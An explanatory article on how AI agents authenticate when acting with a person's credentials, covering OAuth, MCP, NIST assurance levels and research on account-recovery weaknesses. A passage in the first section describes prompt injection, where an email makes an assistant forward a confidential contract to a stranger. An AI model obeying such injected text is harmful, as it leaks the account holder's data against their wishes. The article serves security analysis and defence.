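# Authenticating AI agents that act with a person's credentials

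## What it means for an agent to act with a person's credentials

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has set. People now ask agents to work inside their accounts to answer mail, move appointments or buy tickets. The websites and programming interfaces behind those accounts, called services, restrict access, so an agent must present a credential. A credential is anything the service accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, key, session cookie or token. Usually it belongs to the person or derives from that person's approval. The service then treats what the agent does as the person's own act, or as one the person allowed.

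Before acting on a request, a service checks who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). A hotel clerk who compares a guest's face with a passport is authenticating the guest. The key card the clerk then hands over carries an authorization to open one room until Thursday noon, and it works for anyone holding it.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, separates two checks that a service needs when an agent acts for a person. One confirms that the agent software is what it claims to be. The other confirms who the user is and that they meant to grant these particular permissions. A service can be certain of the user's identity and intent and still know nothing about the software making the request.

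### A work trip

Suppose an employee has a two-day meeting in Rotterdam and tells an assistant to book the trip. The assistant needs access to the employee's mailbox to find the venue and times in the invitation, to the calendar to see which trains or flights fit and to block out the days, and to a payment card.

The employee is the account holder, the person whose accounts and authority the agent uses. The assistant is the agent. The company operating the agent is a separate party that writes the software, often runs it on its own servers, and in many arrangements stores the credentials too. The services are the mail and calendar host, the travel site and whoever processes the card payment. The identity provider is the system that signs a person in and confirms their identity to services, which here is the employer's sign-in page. The employer also has a stake, since the mailbox and the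 card are probably company property and the employee may not be free to lend them out.

### Passwords, browsers and keys

The crudest way to give the assistant access to a mailbox is to type the mailbox password into its settings. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of a standard by which a person lets one application use another, describes several problems with sharing passwords. The application has to store the password for later use, typically in readable form. The account holder cannot limit the application's access to part of the account or to a few days. People reuse passwords, so a leak at one company can open accounts elsewhere. The account holder can cut off an application only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that has it.

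*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) allowed an application to take a user's password and exchange it for a token where trust was high and nothing better was available. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) forbids this, on the grounds that it gives the password more places to leak from, trains people to type passwords into pages other than the real sign-in page, and does not fit sign-ins that need a second factor. The ban covers only the exchange of a password for a token, so it does not apply to an agent that types an employee's password into an ordinary login form, though all the reasons for the ban apply to that agent too.

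An agent can also act for a person without using the password. When someone signs in to a website, the site leaves a session cookie in the browser, a random string that the browser returns with each request so the person doesn't have to sign in again. An agent that clicks and types in this browser can use every open session. This is convenient for the Rotterdam trip because the travel site doesn't have to build anything for agents. But the account holder is never asked which permissions to grant. South warns that agents working through the visual interface bypass the authorization controls that services have built into their programming interfaces. The agent's requests appear to come from the account holder, which is called impersonation. In delegation, the agent acts under its own identity and the service can identify both the agent and the person. If the assistant books the wrong week,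 the travel site's records will show that the employee made the booking.

The third route is the static API key, a long fixed string that a service issues so that programs can call it. A key is better than a password in that an account can usually have several, and its owner can delete one without affecting the others. However, many keys never expire, and a key typically identifies an account or a project, not the program using it. If five agents share one key, the service cannot tell them apart, and deleting the key stops all five. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites survey figures in which 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. Other organizations let agents inherit the credentials of human staff.

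Payment cards belong with these older methods. Anyone who types in a card's number, expiry date and security code can pay with it, unless the bank requires a further check.

### The OAuth exchange

OAuth replaces the borrowed password with a separate credential, issued to one application with limited permissions. In Hardt's 2012 example, a person wants a printing service to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. She signs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The printing service then receives its own token and never handles her password.

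In OAuth, the account holder is the "resource owner", the service is the "resource server", and the application, here the assistant, is the "client". An "authorization server" issues the tokens. The employer's identity provider can be the authorization server for the employee's mailbox and calendar, while a travel site may well run its own.

The company operating the assistant normally registers it with the authorization server first. The server gives the assistant a client identifier, which is a public name, and records the web address to which it should send people back. After registration, the exchange that Hardt and colleagues prescribe runs as follows.

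1. The assistant generates a long random string, the code verifier, and keeps it. From this it computes a second string, the code challenge, as BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier)). Anyone can compute the challenge from the verifier, but nobody can feasibly work backwards. The assistant opens the account holder's browser at the authorization server, passing along its client identifier, the challenge, the return address and the permissions it wants, say to read mail and edit the calendar.
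2. The authorization server signs the account holder in by whatever method it normally uses, and establishes whether the account holder grants the request. It usually does so by showing a consent screen.
3. If the answer is yes, the server sends the browser back to the return address with an authorization code. The code works once and should last ten minutes at most.
4. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorization server, together with the verifier from the first step and proof of its own identity if it has any.
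5. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. If they match, it returns an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
6. The assistant attaches the access token to each request it makes to the mail service, which checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

Sending a code through the browser instead of the token protects the token. Other software might copy the code, but a thief can't exchange it for a token without the verifier. If someone presents the same code a second time, the server must refuse it and should also cancel any tokens it has already issued for that code.

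An access token represents a particular grant, with a scope (the actions and resources it permits) and a lifetime. Scopes are short text labels. OAuth doesn't define any, so each authorization server creates its own, and the assistant can request only the scopes that the mail host offers. If the narrowest is "read mail", an assistant looking for one invitation gets access to the whole mailbox. Access tokens are meant to be short-lived so that a leaked one soon becomes useless. The sample response in Hardt's 2012 text sets a lifetime of one hour.

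Refresh tokens exist because assistants usually need access for longer than an hour. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one, without involving the account holder. The assistant never sends the refresh token to the mail service. The authorization server decides how long the refresh token lasts, and Hardt and colleagues mention a scheme in which it stays valid as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that scheme, an assistant that checks the mailbox daily keeps its access until someone withdraws it.

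Most access tokens are bearer credentials. Like a hotel key card, they work for any party that has them, and the service does not check how that party got them. Hardt and colleagues recommend a stronger form, in which the server ties the token to a secret key and the sender must also prove that it holds the key. They say only that servers "should" do this, so a service that accepts plain bearer tokens still complies.

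OAuth has been described as "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". Its token records what the account holder allowed. Telling an application who the account holder is requires another layer, usually OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth.

Much of the current traffic between agents and services runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a newer open-source standard that reuses this exchange. AI applications use MCP to connect to outside data and tools, such as a database, a calendar or a search engine. An "MCP server" offers a set of tools, and an "MCP client" inside the AI application calls them.

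Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced MCP to replace the custom connector that each new data source had needed (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). By July 2026 its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026). That figure includes automated installs, so it reflects developer activity better than the number of users. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP server acts as the OAuth service and must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue specifically for it. Authorization is optional, however, and servers that run on the user's own machine take credentials from the local environment, which in practice often means a static key. South points out that an MCP server that fetches the employee's mail from a separate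 mail host also needs a credential for that host, and that as of October 2025 this second connection often relied on custom code.

### Three questions, and why agents make them harder

The Rotterdam trip raises three questions. How can the mail host or the travel site know which agent is calling, and for whom? How can the account holder limit the agent to this trip? And how can the account holder, the employer or the service revoke the agent's authority quickly and completely? In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put much the same questions to industry on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to grant only the necessary privileges when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions, and how to issue, update and revoke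 its keys. Their proposed project covers agents inside an organization and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The Rotterdam trip falls only partly within that scope, because it starts in the company calendar and ends on a public travel site.

Specialists disagree about how well existing identity systems work for agents. Otsuka and colleagues write that systems designed for human users "have collapsed" under agents. South writes that OAuth works well when an agent acts while its user is present and stays within one organization's systems, but falls short when the agent runs on its own or crosses between organizations. South's account fits the evidence better, since Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate OAuth 2.0 as a partial solution that handles a single handover of authority well. In the trip example, existing systems can therefore handle access to the calendar more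 easily than the other steps.

The exchange is designed for a person at a browser, and one is there when the assistant first asks for access, but the assistant may work alone after that. If told to wait for a cheaper fare, it may find one at three in the morning two days later. Office systems commonly sign people out after a period of inactivity because they have probably left their desks, but an agent that polls a mailbox all night never looks inactive. South suggests Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a protocol in which the authorization server sends an approval request to the account holder's phone while the agent continues with other work. Otsuka and colleagues object that human approval of this sort cannot keep pace with autonomous agents. They can both be right, because it is reasonable to ask someone to approve an €800 payment, but a person who gets forty prompts a day would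 soon approve them reflexively.

Agents also choose their own steps. A person who lets a photo-printing service read their photos can guess in advance everything it will do. The assistant, however, might book a train, or find the trains full and book a flight, or write to the host to ask whether the meeting could start later. Whoever sets its permissions beforehand has to either grant enough for all of these or accept that it will keep stopping to ask for more. South describes the first option as at odds with the principle of least privilege, the rule that software should have only the access its task requires. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a flawless proof of an agent's identity doesn't establish what the agent will do next.

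Conventional software acts on button clicks and filled-in forms, which leave a fairly clear record of what the person wanted. An agent interprets free text, and the employee may forward it a long email thread, much of it written by other people, with the words "sort this out". Anyone who knows the employee's address can get a message to the assistant, and the message can contain instructions that the assistant follows as if the employee had given them. This attack is called prompt injection. Suppose the employee has approved a scope that includes sending mail, and one such message gets the assistant to forward the Rotterdam contract to a stranger. The mail host delivers the forwarded email because the access token is genuine and unexpired, belongs to the right assistant, and permits sending.

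## What identity assurance levels certify, and what they say about an agent

Even if the employee whose assistant forwarded the Rotterdam contract signed in by the strongest method the employer offers, the mail host would still have delivered the email. Organizations use assurance levels to state formally how far they trust an identity check or a sign-in. One question is whether the same levels can express trust in an agent.

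The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the identity assurance scale that federal agencies use and private companies may adopt. It released the scale's fourth revision in July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments.

### Three separate grades

Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the main volume, grade three things separately, each from 1 to 3.

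The identity assurance level (IAL) grades identity proofing, the check that an account belongs to a particular real person. At IAL1 the provider compares a few basic details with credible records. IAL2 requires more evidence and stricter checks. At IAL3 a trained staff member meets the applicant on site and collects at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint.

The authentication assurance level (AAL) grades a sign-in by how confident one can be that the person signing in is the one to whom the provider registered the authenticator. The authenticator is the password, phone app or key used to sign in.

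The federation assurance level (FAL) grades the message in which an identity provider vouches for someone to a service. At FAL1, one signed message may be used at several services. At FAL2, the message must be addressed to a single service, and that service must have started the exchange. At FAL3, the person must also prove directly to the service that they hold an authenticator, so an attacker who controls the identity provider still can't get in.

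An organization chooses its levels by estimating the harm an intruder could do. It starts at level 1 for limited harm, level 2 for serious harm, and level 3 for severe or catastrophic harm, then adjusts for privacy, usability and known threats. The levels for identity proofing, authentication and federation need not match. For example, a service that doesn't need real names can skip proofing and still require a strong sign-in.

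The federation volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires the identity provider to tell the service which levels apply to each transaction, or that it makes no claim about the IAL or AAL. The service sets the minimum level it will accept and may require a higher one for riskier actions. In NIST's example, an operator can view the status of a dam after an AAL2 sign-in but needs AAL3 to change the flow of water. This approach treats the level of a sign-in as a reason to trust an action, an inference that is in doubt when an agent acts with the person's credentials.

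### What each sign-in level demands

Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) set out the requirements in detail in the authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines*. They sort evidence into three factors: something a person knows (a password), something they have (a phone or a security key) and something they are (a fingerprint). A password plus a PIN is still one factor, because both are things a person knows.

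| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One | Two different ones | Two different ones, including a cryptographic key |
| Resists phishing | Optional | The service must offer a method that does | Mandatory |
| Authentication intent | Optional | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Key may leave its device | Yes | Yes | No |
| New sign-in at the latest after | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (mandatory) |
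| Session ends after inactivity of | No limit necessary | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

NIST's summary table lists all the time limits as recommendations, but the binding text requires the 12-hour limit at AAL3. At AAL2, someone whose session has lapsed through inactivity may resume it with just a password or a fingerprint, while AAL3 requires the full sign-in again.

Both time limits are meant to confirm that the person is still there. Any activity in the session restarts the inactivity limit, but only a new sign-in restarts the longer one.

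Authentication intent covers only a person's wish to sign in, not what they mean to do afterward. A sign-in demonstrates it if the person has to respond explicitly to each request, for instance by pressing a button on a security key or typing in a code from a phone. A face scan alone may not count, since a phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while they are doing something else, so the phone must also ask for a tap. The aim is to stop malicious software on a computer from using an authenticator without its owner's knowledge.

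The European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014 grades electronic identification as low, substantial or high, according to how much confidence it gives in a claimed identity. Each level covers enrolment, the issuing of the sign-in method and the sign-in itself, which NIST would grade separately. The implementing rules of 2015 require one factor at low and two at substantial, where every sign-in must also generate a fresh proof that an eavesdropper can't reuse. At high, the method must withstand copying and tampering by capable attackers, and its holder must be able to protect it reliably against use by others. This comes close to a rule against lending, but it covers only what the holder can prevent, and an employee who hands the method to an assistant has chosen to allow its use. The EU scheme also identifies companies and other legal persons, which NIST's does not. An AI agent is neither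 a natural nor a legal person, so it has no level of its own under either scheme.

### Software and shared authenticators

The main volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok et al.) uses "person" only for natural persons. It lists several subjects that it does not explicitly address, including machine-to-machine authentication and access to programming interfaces on someone's behalf. An assistant calling a mail service with an OAuth token is an example of the latter.

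NIST named its 2017 revision "Digital Identity Guidelines" partly so that later revisions could add device identity or machine-to-machine authentication, according to its *Change Log*. Hilbig, Kupris and Schreck (2024), in *Machines Have Identities Too!*, observed that NIST wrote that revision about generic "subjects" and that its guidance might therefore extend to devices. The glossary of the new authentication volume rules this out by defining a subject as "a natural person."

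The section on artificial intelligence in the main volume of NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines covers AI used inside identity systems, such as software that matches faces, checks documents or detects fraud. GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, a co-author of the guidelines, thinks that agents acting for people will need a new set of controls and that multi-factor authentication is very different for a machine. NIST's 2026 request to industry about agent identity addresses the same problem.

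Under NIST's authentication volume, account holders are responsible for keeping their secrets private. Temoshok and colleagues designed the protections at each level to guard against theft, and they write that very few technical controls can detect or prevent deliberate sharing. People can share passwords and one-time codes, or approve a prompt on their phone to let someone else in. Some makers of passkeys (cryptographic keys that a phone or computer uses to sign in to a particular site) even encourage sharing them, as safer than sharing passwords. An employer can block passkey sharing on devices it manages, but an agency serving the public cannot, and NIST advises it to assume that people may be sharing any passkey that can be copied between devices.

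An employee who gives an assistant a password breaks a duty that the guidelines assign to account holders, but the resulting sign-in can still meet every technical requirement of its assurance level.

### One email, four ways of sending it

Suppose the employee works from nine to five. At eight in the evening, the assistant emails the Rotterdam host from the employee's account to ask whether the meeting can start later. How the assistant got access to the account determines what the mail host may infer from this request.

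| The agent… | Right account? | Person present? | Person intends this action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| types the password and one-time code | Yes | Unknown, even at sign-in | No evidence |
| inherits a signed-in browser | Yes | At sign-in only | No evidence |
| holds a token issued after the person signed in | Yes | At approval only | Approved this type of action |
| presents a key of its own | Only if someone has linked the key to it | No | No evidence from the key |

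When an assistant signs in with a person's password and a code from their phone app, the mail host may record an AAL2 sign-in, because the two are different factors. But a typed code proves only that it reached whoever typed it. NIST therefore does not count typed codes as resistant to phishing, since a fake site can collect one and relay it to the real site before it expires. The assistant relays the code in the same way, but with the person's permission.

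Whether the employee took part in the sign-in depends on how the assistant got the code. If the employee copied it from their phone into a chat, they were at least awake and cooperating. If they stored the secret that generates the codes in the assistant's settings, next to the password, they may have been absent when the assistant signed in. The mail host receives the same six digits either way. NIST also accepts typing such a code as evidence of authentication intent, so the assistant's typing counts as evidence that the employee meant to sign in.

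**Inheriting a signed-in browser.** Here the employee did sign in, at 9 a.m., with a security key at AAL3. If the employee left at 5 p.m. and the assistant did nothing, the 15-minute inactivity limit would end the session at 5:15. But the assistant keeps clicking, and the mail host counts each click as activity, so the AAL3 session stays live until the 12-hour limit at 9 p.m., even though nobody has been at the keyboard since 5. At AAL2, where the limit is 24 hours, the session could last until the next morning.

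Signing in through the employer can extend this further, because the identity provider's session and the service's session run independently. When the service's session expires, the identity provider may confirm the employee's identity again based on its own open session, without asking the employee for anything. NIST leaves it to the service to decide whether that is good enough.

Fraud monitoring is of limited help in detecting agents. NIST suggests that services monitor location, network address, device characteristics, typing rhythm and the pace of use. An assistant working in the employee's own browser shares the first three with the employee, so only rhythm and pace can reveal it. An assistant running on its operator's servers is easier to detect because it connects from a cloud provider's address, which NIST mentions as a possible reason for extra checks.

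When an agent holds a token, the mail host can tell which account the token covers and, if the application has proved its identity, which application the employee approved. The authentication volume says a service must not treat an access token, without other signals, as a sign that the person is there. Unlike the password and the browser session, the token gives some evidence of intent, because the employee agreed that this application could send mail. That agreement does not show that they wanted this email.

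If the assistant signs its request with a private key that only it holds, the mail host can verify that the holder of that key sent the request. The employee or the employer must have decided separately, beforehand, whose mailbox the key may open. This is the only case in which the mail host has no reason to mistake the assistant for the employee, because nothing suggests that the employee is present.

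In the main volume, Temoshok and colleagues describe an online tax service used by people who check their own returns and by professional preparers who file for clients. The agency assesses the risks of each group separately. An agent with its own key would have roughly the same role as a tax preparer, except that the preparer is a person whose identity the agency can proof.

The advantage can easily disappear because NIST requires providers to let people register several authenticators on one account, in case they lose one. If the employee registers the assistant's key as one of their own, the mail host can again identify only the employee.

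### Why a high level does not carry over to the agent's actions

The cases support a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. An AAL grades a sign-in. NIST describes it as a measure of "the strength of an authentication transaction".
2. Sessions and tokens allow later requests to rely on that sign-in without repeating it.
3. To get from the sign-in to a later request, a service has to assume that the same person is still there, and that the software sends only what this person tells it to send. The renewal rules test the assumption about presence from time to time. No part of the AAL tests the assumption about the software.
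4. When an agent acts, the person may be absent, and the agent itself has chosen the request.
5. So a high AAL at sign-in is not evidence that the person made, or wanted, the agent's later request.

The authentication volume recommends that a session inherit the level of the sign-in that opened it. A service needs that level only to know how sure it can be about who opened the session, so premise 2 does not concede that every request in an AAL3 session is an AAL3 request. NIST allows the service to treat the session as having a lower level but forbids it to assume a higher one. The requirement for fresh sign-ins would also make little sense if the inherited level established who was at the keyboard hours later. With tokens, where the person is most likely to be gone, NIST expressly forbids inferring that the person is present.

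Premise 4 is also open to doubt, because ordinary mail programs have fetched messages overnight for decades and nobody thinks they undermine sign-in levels. NIST even defines a session as running between a service and the software that the person is using, and an assistant is software. The two cases are alike in presence, since the mail program's owner is asleep too, but they differ in intent. Someone who sets up a mail program knows that it will fetch mail every few minutes, so that decision covers everything it does later. The employee who told the assistant to "sort this out" did not know that it would write to the host in Rotterdam. The argument is therefore strongest against agents with wide discretion and much weaker against a program that can do only one thing.

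The harder objection is that malware on the employee's laptop can also use an AAL3 session to send requests the employee never made. It can even let a remote attacker use a security key that is plugged in. Similarly, in cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a signed-in browser send a request such as a bank transfer. Security specialists don't conclude from this that AAL3 is worthless. According to this objection, either agents raise no new problem or the levels never meant much.

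The objection is right that the levels never certified individual actions, for people or for agents. Attributing a session's actions to the person who signed in has always been an inference that could be wrong. It is usually right for human sessions because malware doesn't control most of them, and when it does, a technician can fix the problem. With an agent, the assumption that the person is present fails whenever the employee is away, and being able to leave it working is much of the reason for having an agent. A technician has nothing to fix, because the software is doing its job. Prompt injection makes the inference even less reliable, since it needs no malicious code on any machine. NIST's main remedy for a compromised computer, an authenticator that needs a physical press, works at sign-in, before the agent starts.

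The objection also suggests a remedy. To guard against malware, a service can require a fresh sign-in before a dangerous action, as the dam operator's does before anyone changes the flow. This works equally well when an agent is using the session, because it brings the absent employee back. However, it is stronger evidence that the employee is present than that they intend the action. Pressing the button on a security key shows that the employee was willing to sign in again. The details of the payment or email appear on a separate screen, which the agent may have filled in and the employee may not read.

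### What a level for an agent would have to grade

An agent can't have a fingerprint or remember a password the way a person does, so the three authentication factors don't apply to it. A service would instead need grades for the agent's key, the software using that key, and the agent's connection to a person.

Hilbig and colleagues keep NIST's three levels but grade a device by how it protects its credential. They designed the scheme for laptops and phones and published it before NIST finished the fourth revision of its guidelines. The lowest level accepts any credential, including a session cookie or a secret shared by several devices. The middle level requires a software-protected secret unique to the device and a challenge-response protocol, in which the device answers a new challenge each time without sending the secret. The top level requires hardware, such as a security chip, that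 keeps the secret from leaving the device. Five assistants sharing one API key would be at the lowest level, and an assistant with its own private key in the operating system's certificate store would reach the middle level.

Hilbig and colleagues also propose that the identity provider issue a signed "device token" that can carry the device's level, so that a service receives information about the device as well as the person. The same separation would suit agents. For example, a mail host could receive confirmation that the employee had signed in at AAL3, along with a separate statement that the assistant kept its key in an ordinary file.

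*Integrity of the runtime.* A well-guarded key shows which machine signed a request, but the program on that machine may have changed. NIST already addresses part of this problem with attestation, which is signed information about where an authenticator or computer comes from and whether it is in good order. For an agent, attestation would also have to cover the software, the model, the standing instructions and the connected tools. Even then, it could only confirm that the expected agent is running. An injected instruction arrives as ordinary text and doesn't change the program, so an agent could pass this check while forwarding the contract.

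An assistant could be graded on how strongly it is tied to a proofed person. This grade would depend on how carefully the employee was proofed, how strongly the employee had signed in when approving the assistant, and whether the approval named this particular assistant. Under NIST's rules, a session can never have a higher level than the sign-in behind it, and someone who adds a new authenticator to an account must generally sign in at the level that the authenticator will serve, or at the highest level the account supports if that is lower. By the same logic, the tie should rank no higher than its weakest link. An assistant that an employee approved after signing in with only a password would have a weak tie, even if the assistant's own key were strong.

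These grades should stay separate, as NIST's do, because a single number would hide cases where an agent is strong on one and weak on another. An agent with a hardware-protected key and flawless software may have no permission to open the mailbox. Another may have the employee's approval at AAL3 but keep its key where any program can read it. None of the grades measures whether the employee wanted a particular email sent, so an agent that scored well on all three could still misread "sort this out".

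## How account recovery fails: the research record

An assurance level grades the way a person normally signs in. But people forget passwords and lose their phones, so nearly every service also has an account recovery procedure for people who can't sign in normally. The person might click a link in an email, type in a code they printed earlier, or talk to a support clerk. In each case the service gives control of the account to someone who has not shown the usual authenticator, so recovery is a second way in for attackers as well as account holders.

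Rao and Sonkeri (2025) argue in *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that recovery is hard to secure because a service cannot reliably tell an owner's request from a convincing imitation and does not control the mailboxes and phone numbers to which it sends codes. They add that sign-in has moved from passwords to fingerprints and passkeys, while recovery still depends on email and text messages.

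### The weakest-path rule

Suppose an attacker can choose among k ways into an account, which would cost c₁, c₂, …, cₖ in money, effort and risk. A sensible attacker takes the cheapest, so the cost of breaking in is

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₖ)

Under this weakest-path rule, making a path harder raises C only if that path is the easiest one. Adding a path can lower C but never raise it. Services keep adding paths because each one makes the account holder less likely to be locked out permanently.

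Li, Wang and Sun (2018), in *Email as a Master Key*, define a recovery method as a set of proofs that a person must supply together. A site may offer several methods, any one of which is enough to recover the account. An attacker therefore needs to complete only the method that takes the least total effort, which is the sum of the effort for each proof as long as each has to be obtained separately.

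Suppose the Rotterdam employee's account at the travel site has three ways in: a passkey on the employee's phone, a reset link sent by email, and a telephone help desk. At made-up prices, stealing the phone and getting past its lock costs an attacker €20,000, getting into the mailbox by luring the employee to a fake sign-in page costs €300, and making a convincing call to the help desk costs €50. So C is €50, and it stays €50 if the travel site replaces the passkey with a security key that costs €200,000 to defeat.

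If the site instead trains its clerks until a successful call costs €2,000, C rises to €300 and the mailbox becomes the weak point. The travel site can't fix the mailbox, which another company runs with its own sign-in and recovery methods. The €300 is the cost of the cheapest way into the mailbox. If the employee protects the mailbox with a passkey, and the mail company leaves no way around it for less than €2,000, C rises to €2,000 and the help desk is the weak point again.

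The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker. A flatmate may be able to pick up the phone and guess its PIN, while a criminal abroad would find it much easier to call the help desk, so the same account has a different C for each of them. Delay and the risk of discovery also raise C. A reset that takes a week and warns the owner is harder to abuse than an instant one that requires the same proof.

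Removing passwords does not solve the recovery problem. Kunke, Wiefling and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication*, assessed 12 ways of recovering accounts that use FIDO2, the technology behind passkeys. Some relied on a password, which defeats the purpose of passwordless login. A spare security key avoids this, but its owner has to register it separately at every site and, after losing the main key, remove that key from every site.

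### Secret questions

In 2009 the four most popular webmail providers (AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo) all used personal questions to reset passwords. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) asked participants to answer the providers' questions and then asked people who knew them to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their webmail passwords guessed 17% of the answers. A stranger could have guessed 13% within five attempts by trying other participants' most popular answers, though the researchers attributed this partly to having recruited people from the same area. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

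*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) used much more data, from Google's own users. A blog post about the work, *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), describes an analysis of hundreds of millions of questions and answers used in millions of recovery claims. A single guess, "pizza", would match the favorite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users. With ten guesses, an attacker would have a 39% chance of naming a Korean-speaking user's city of birth. Among English-speaking users in the US, 40% could not recall their answers when they needed them. Questions that looked safer were harder to remember, and only 9% of people could recall their frequent-flyer number.

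Some people answer security questions falsely to make their answers harder to guess, but this backfires because many people invent the same answers. It is unclear how common this is, because two accounts use the same figure differently. Bursztein and Caron write that 37% of people deliberately answer falsely, whereas Bonneau and colleagues write that 37% of those who admitted giving false answers did so for security.

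Asking two questions instead of one does not solve the problem. Bursztein and Caron calculated that it would keep out most attackers but also about two in five owners. With ten guesses, an attacker has a 6.9% chance of getting someone's city of birth and a 14.6% chance of getting their father's middle name. Multiplying the two gives about a 1% chance of getting both. But users recall these answers only 79% and 74% of the time, and the same multiplication gives about a 59% chance of recalling both.

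The US users who often failed with security questions succeeded more than 80% of the time with a code sent by text message and nearly 75% of the time with one sent by email. Google was already using questions only as a last resort, and the team advised other sites to switch to codes. A site that switches makes its accounts depend on the security of the phone number or mailbox that receives the codes.

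### One mailbox, many accounts

Resetting passwords by email assumes that a person's mailbox is at least as secure as every account that relies on it (*Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes*, 2017). Among the 500 websites with the most traffic, Li and colleagues found 239 that had a recovery procedure and let them open an account. At 213 of these (89.1%), anyone with access to the registered mailbox could reset the password.

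A new password does not always let an attacker in. Twelve of the 213 sites also asked for a username that could not be found in the mailbox. To find sites that block suspicious logins, the researchers signed in from one computer every day for a week, then tried again three weeks later, posing as a user in another country with a different browser and operating system. Seven more sites blocked this login. On the remaining 194 sites, or 81.1% of the 239, an attacker needed only the mailbox to get into the account.

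Li and colleagues counted sites with optional two-factor sign-in as vulnerable because the option was off by default and few people turned it on, so their figure describes typical users of the time better than those who had enabled it. None of the six financial sites in the sample let anyone reset a password with only access to the mailbox. The mail providers were less careful. Six of eleven accepted six-character passwords, and only four could check for unusual logins.

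Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of sign-in research, report that an attacker who has the master account generally takes over the accounts behind it one after another. They also report that users underestimate how much their accounts depend on each other.

Wang, Arora and Reiter (2025) made the most recent measurement in *The 2FA Illusion*, studying how password resets affect two-factor sign-in on 50 major sites between August and October 2024. They wrote each site's rules as logic. Let X stand for access to the account, P for the password and S for a code sent by text message. A site that requires both a password and a code has the rule X ⇐ P ∧ S, meaning that P and S together are enough for X. If the site also lets people reset the password with a texted code, then P ⇐ S, and replacing P with S reduces the rule to X ⇐ S. An attacker who can get the texted codes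 can then get into the account without knowing the password, even though the sign-in page still asks for both.

If the password is reset by email instead (P ⇐ E), then X ⇐ E ∧ S, and the attacker still needs both E and S. The weakness comes from using the same factor to reset the password and to sign in. Wang and colleagues found that one factor other than the password was enough to get in at 12 of the 33 sites that offered two-factor sign-in (36.4%).

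They also calculated how many sites an attacker could enter with particular things in hand, first by signing in directly and then by using resets as well.

| What the attacker holds | Single-factor sign-in (49 sites): directly | With resets | Two-factor sign-in (33 sites): directly | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 16.3% | 89.8% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Text messages | 16.3% | 63.3% | 0% | 27.3% |
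| Phone, but not the mail on it | 40.8% | 69.4% | 42.4% | 69.7% |
| Phone and the mail on it | 44.9% | 98.0% | 42.4% | 100% |

Two-factor sign-in helps against an attacker who has broken into only the victim's mailbox, cutting the share of sites open to that attacker from 89.8% to 18.2%. It makes almost no difference against someone who has the victim's unlocked phone. "Illusion" is therefore a fair description for phone theft but too harsh for mailbox theft. The true shares could be higher or lower, because Wang and colleagues left out support staff, who can open further ways in, and checks for suspicious logins, which can block some. No site they tested relied on passkeys alone, so the travel site's mix of strong and weak paths is typical.

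Li and colleagues proposed a remedy that leaves the reset process as it is. The site would mark its reset emails with a special header, and the mail provider would hide the contents of a marked email until the reader passed a second check, such as a code sent to their phone. The researchers roughly estimated that recovery messages make up only 0.4% of mail, so the extra step would rarely bother anyone. It would also stop an assistant with access to the mailbox from reading reset links.

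### Losing the second factor

Two-factor sign-in creates a new kind of lockout, in which someone knows the password but has lost the phone. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) examined how sites handle this, starting with the help pages of 1,303 sites that offer two-factor sign-in. The most common recovery methods were contacting support (37.7%) and using a backup code saved earlier (34.6%), while 24.6% of sites published nothing about recovery.

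The researchers then tested recovery themselves by opening accounts at 71 sites in August and September 2022 and turning on the first option each site offered for a second factor. After a week they tried to get back in without that factor, while still having the password and access to the mailbox. Where a site had no automatic procedure, they wrote to its support staff that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet.

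Researchers regained 37 of 71 accounts (52%), lost 30, and got no answer about the other four. For 26 of the 37, access to the mailbox was enough. Four sites let them in at the first request with no questions. Others asked for details such as the account's creation date, which anyone reading the mailbox could look up. Three sites waited 3 to 14 days before removing the second factor and emailed repeated warnings in the meantime.

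Backup codes often didn't make account recovery stricter, as they should have. Of the 39 sites where the researchers had saved such codes, 22 let them in without one. At two sites built for teams, support staff asked the account's owner to approve the user's request. The researchers were both owner and user, so they approved their own request from the same mailbox.

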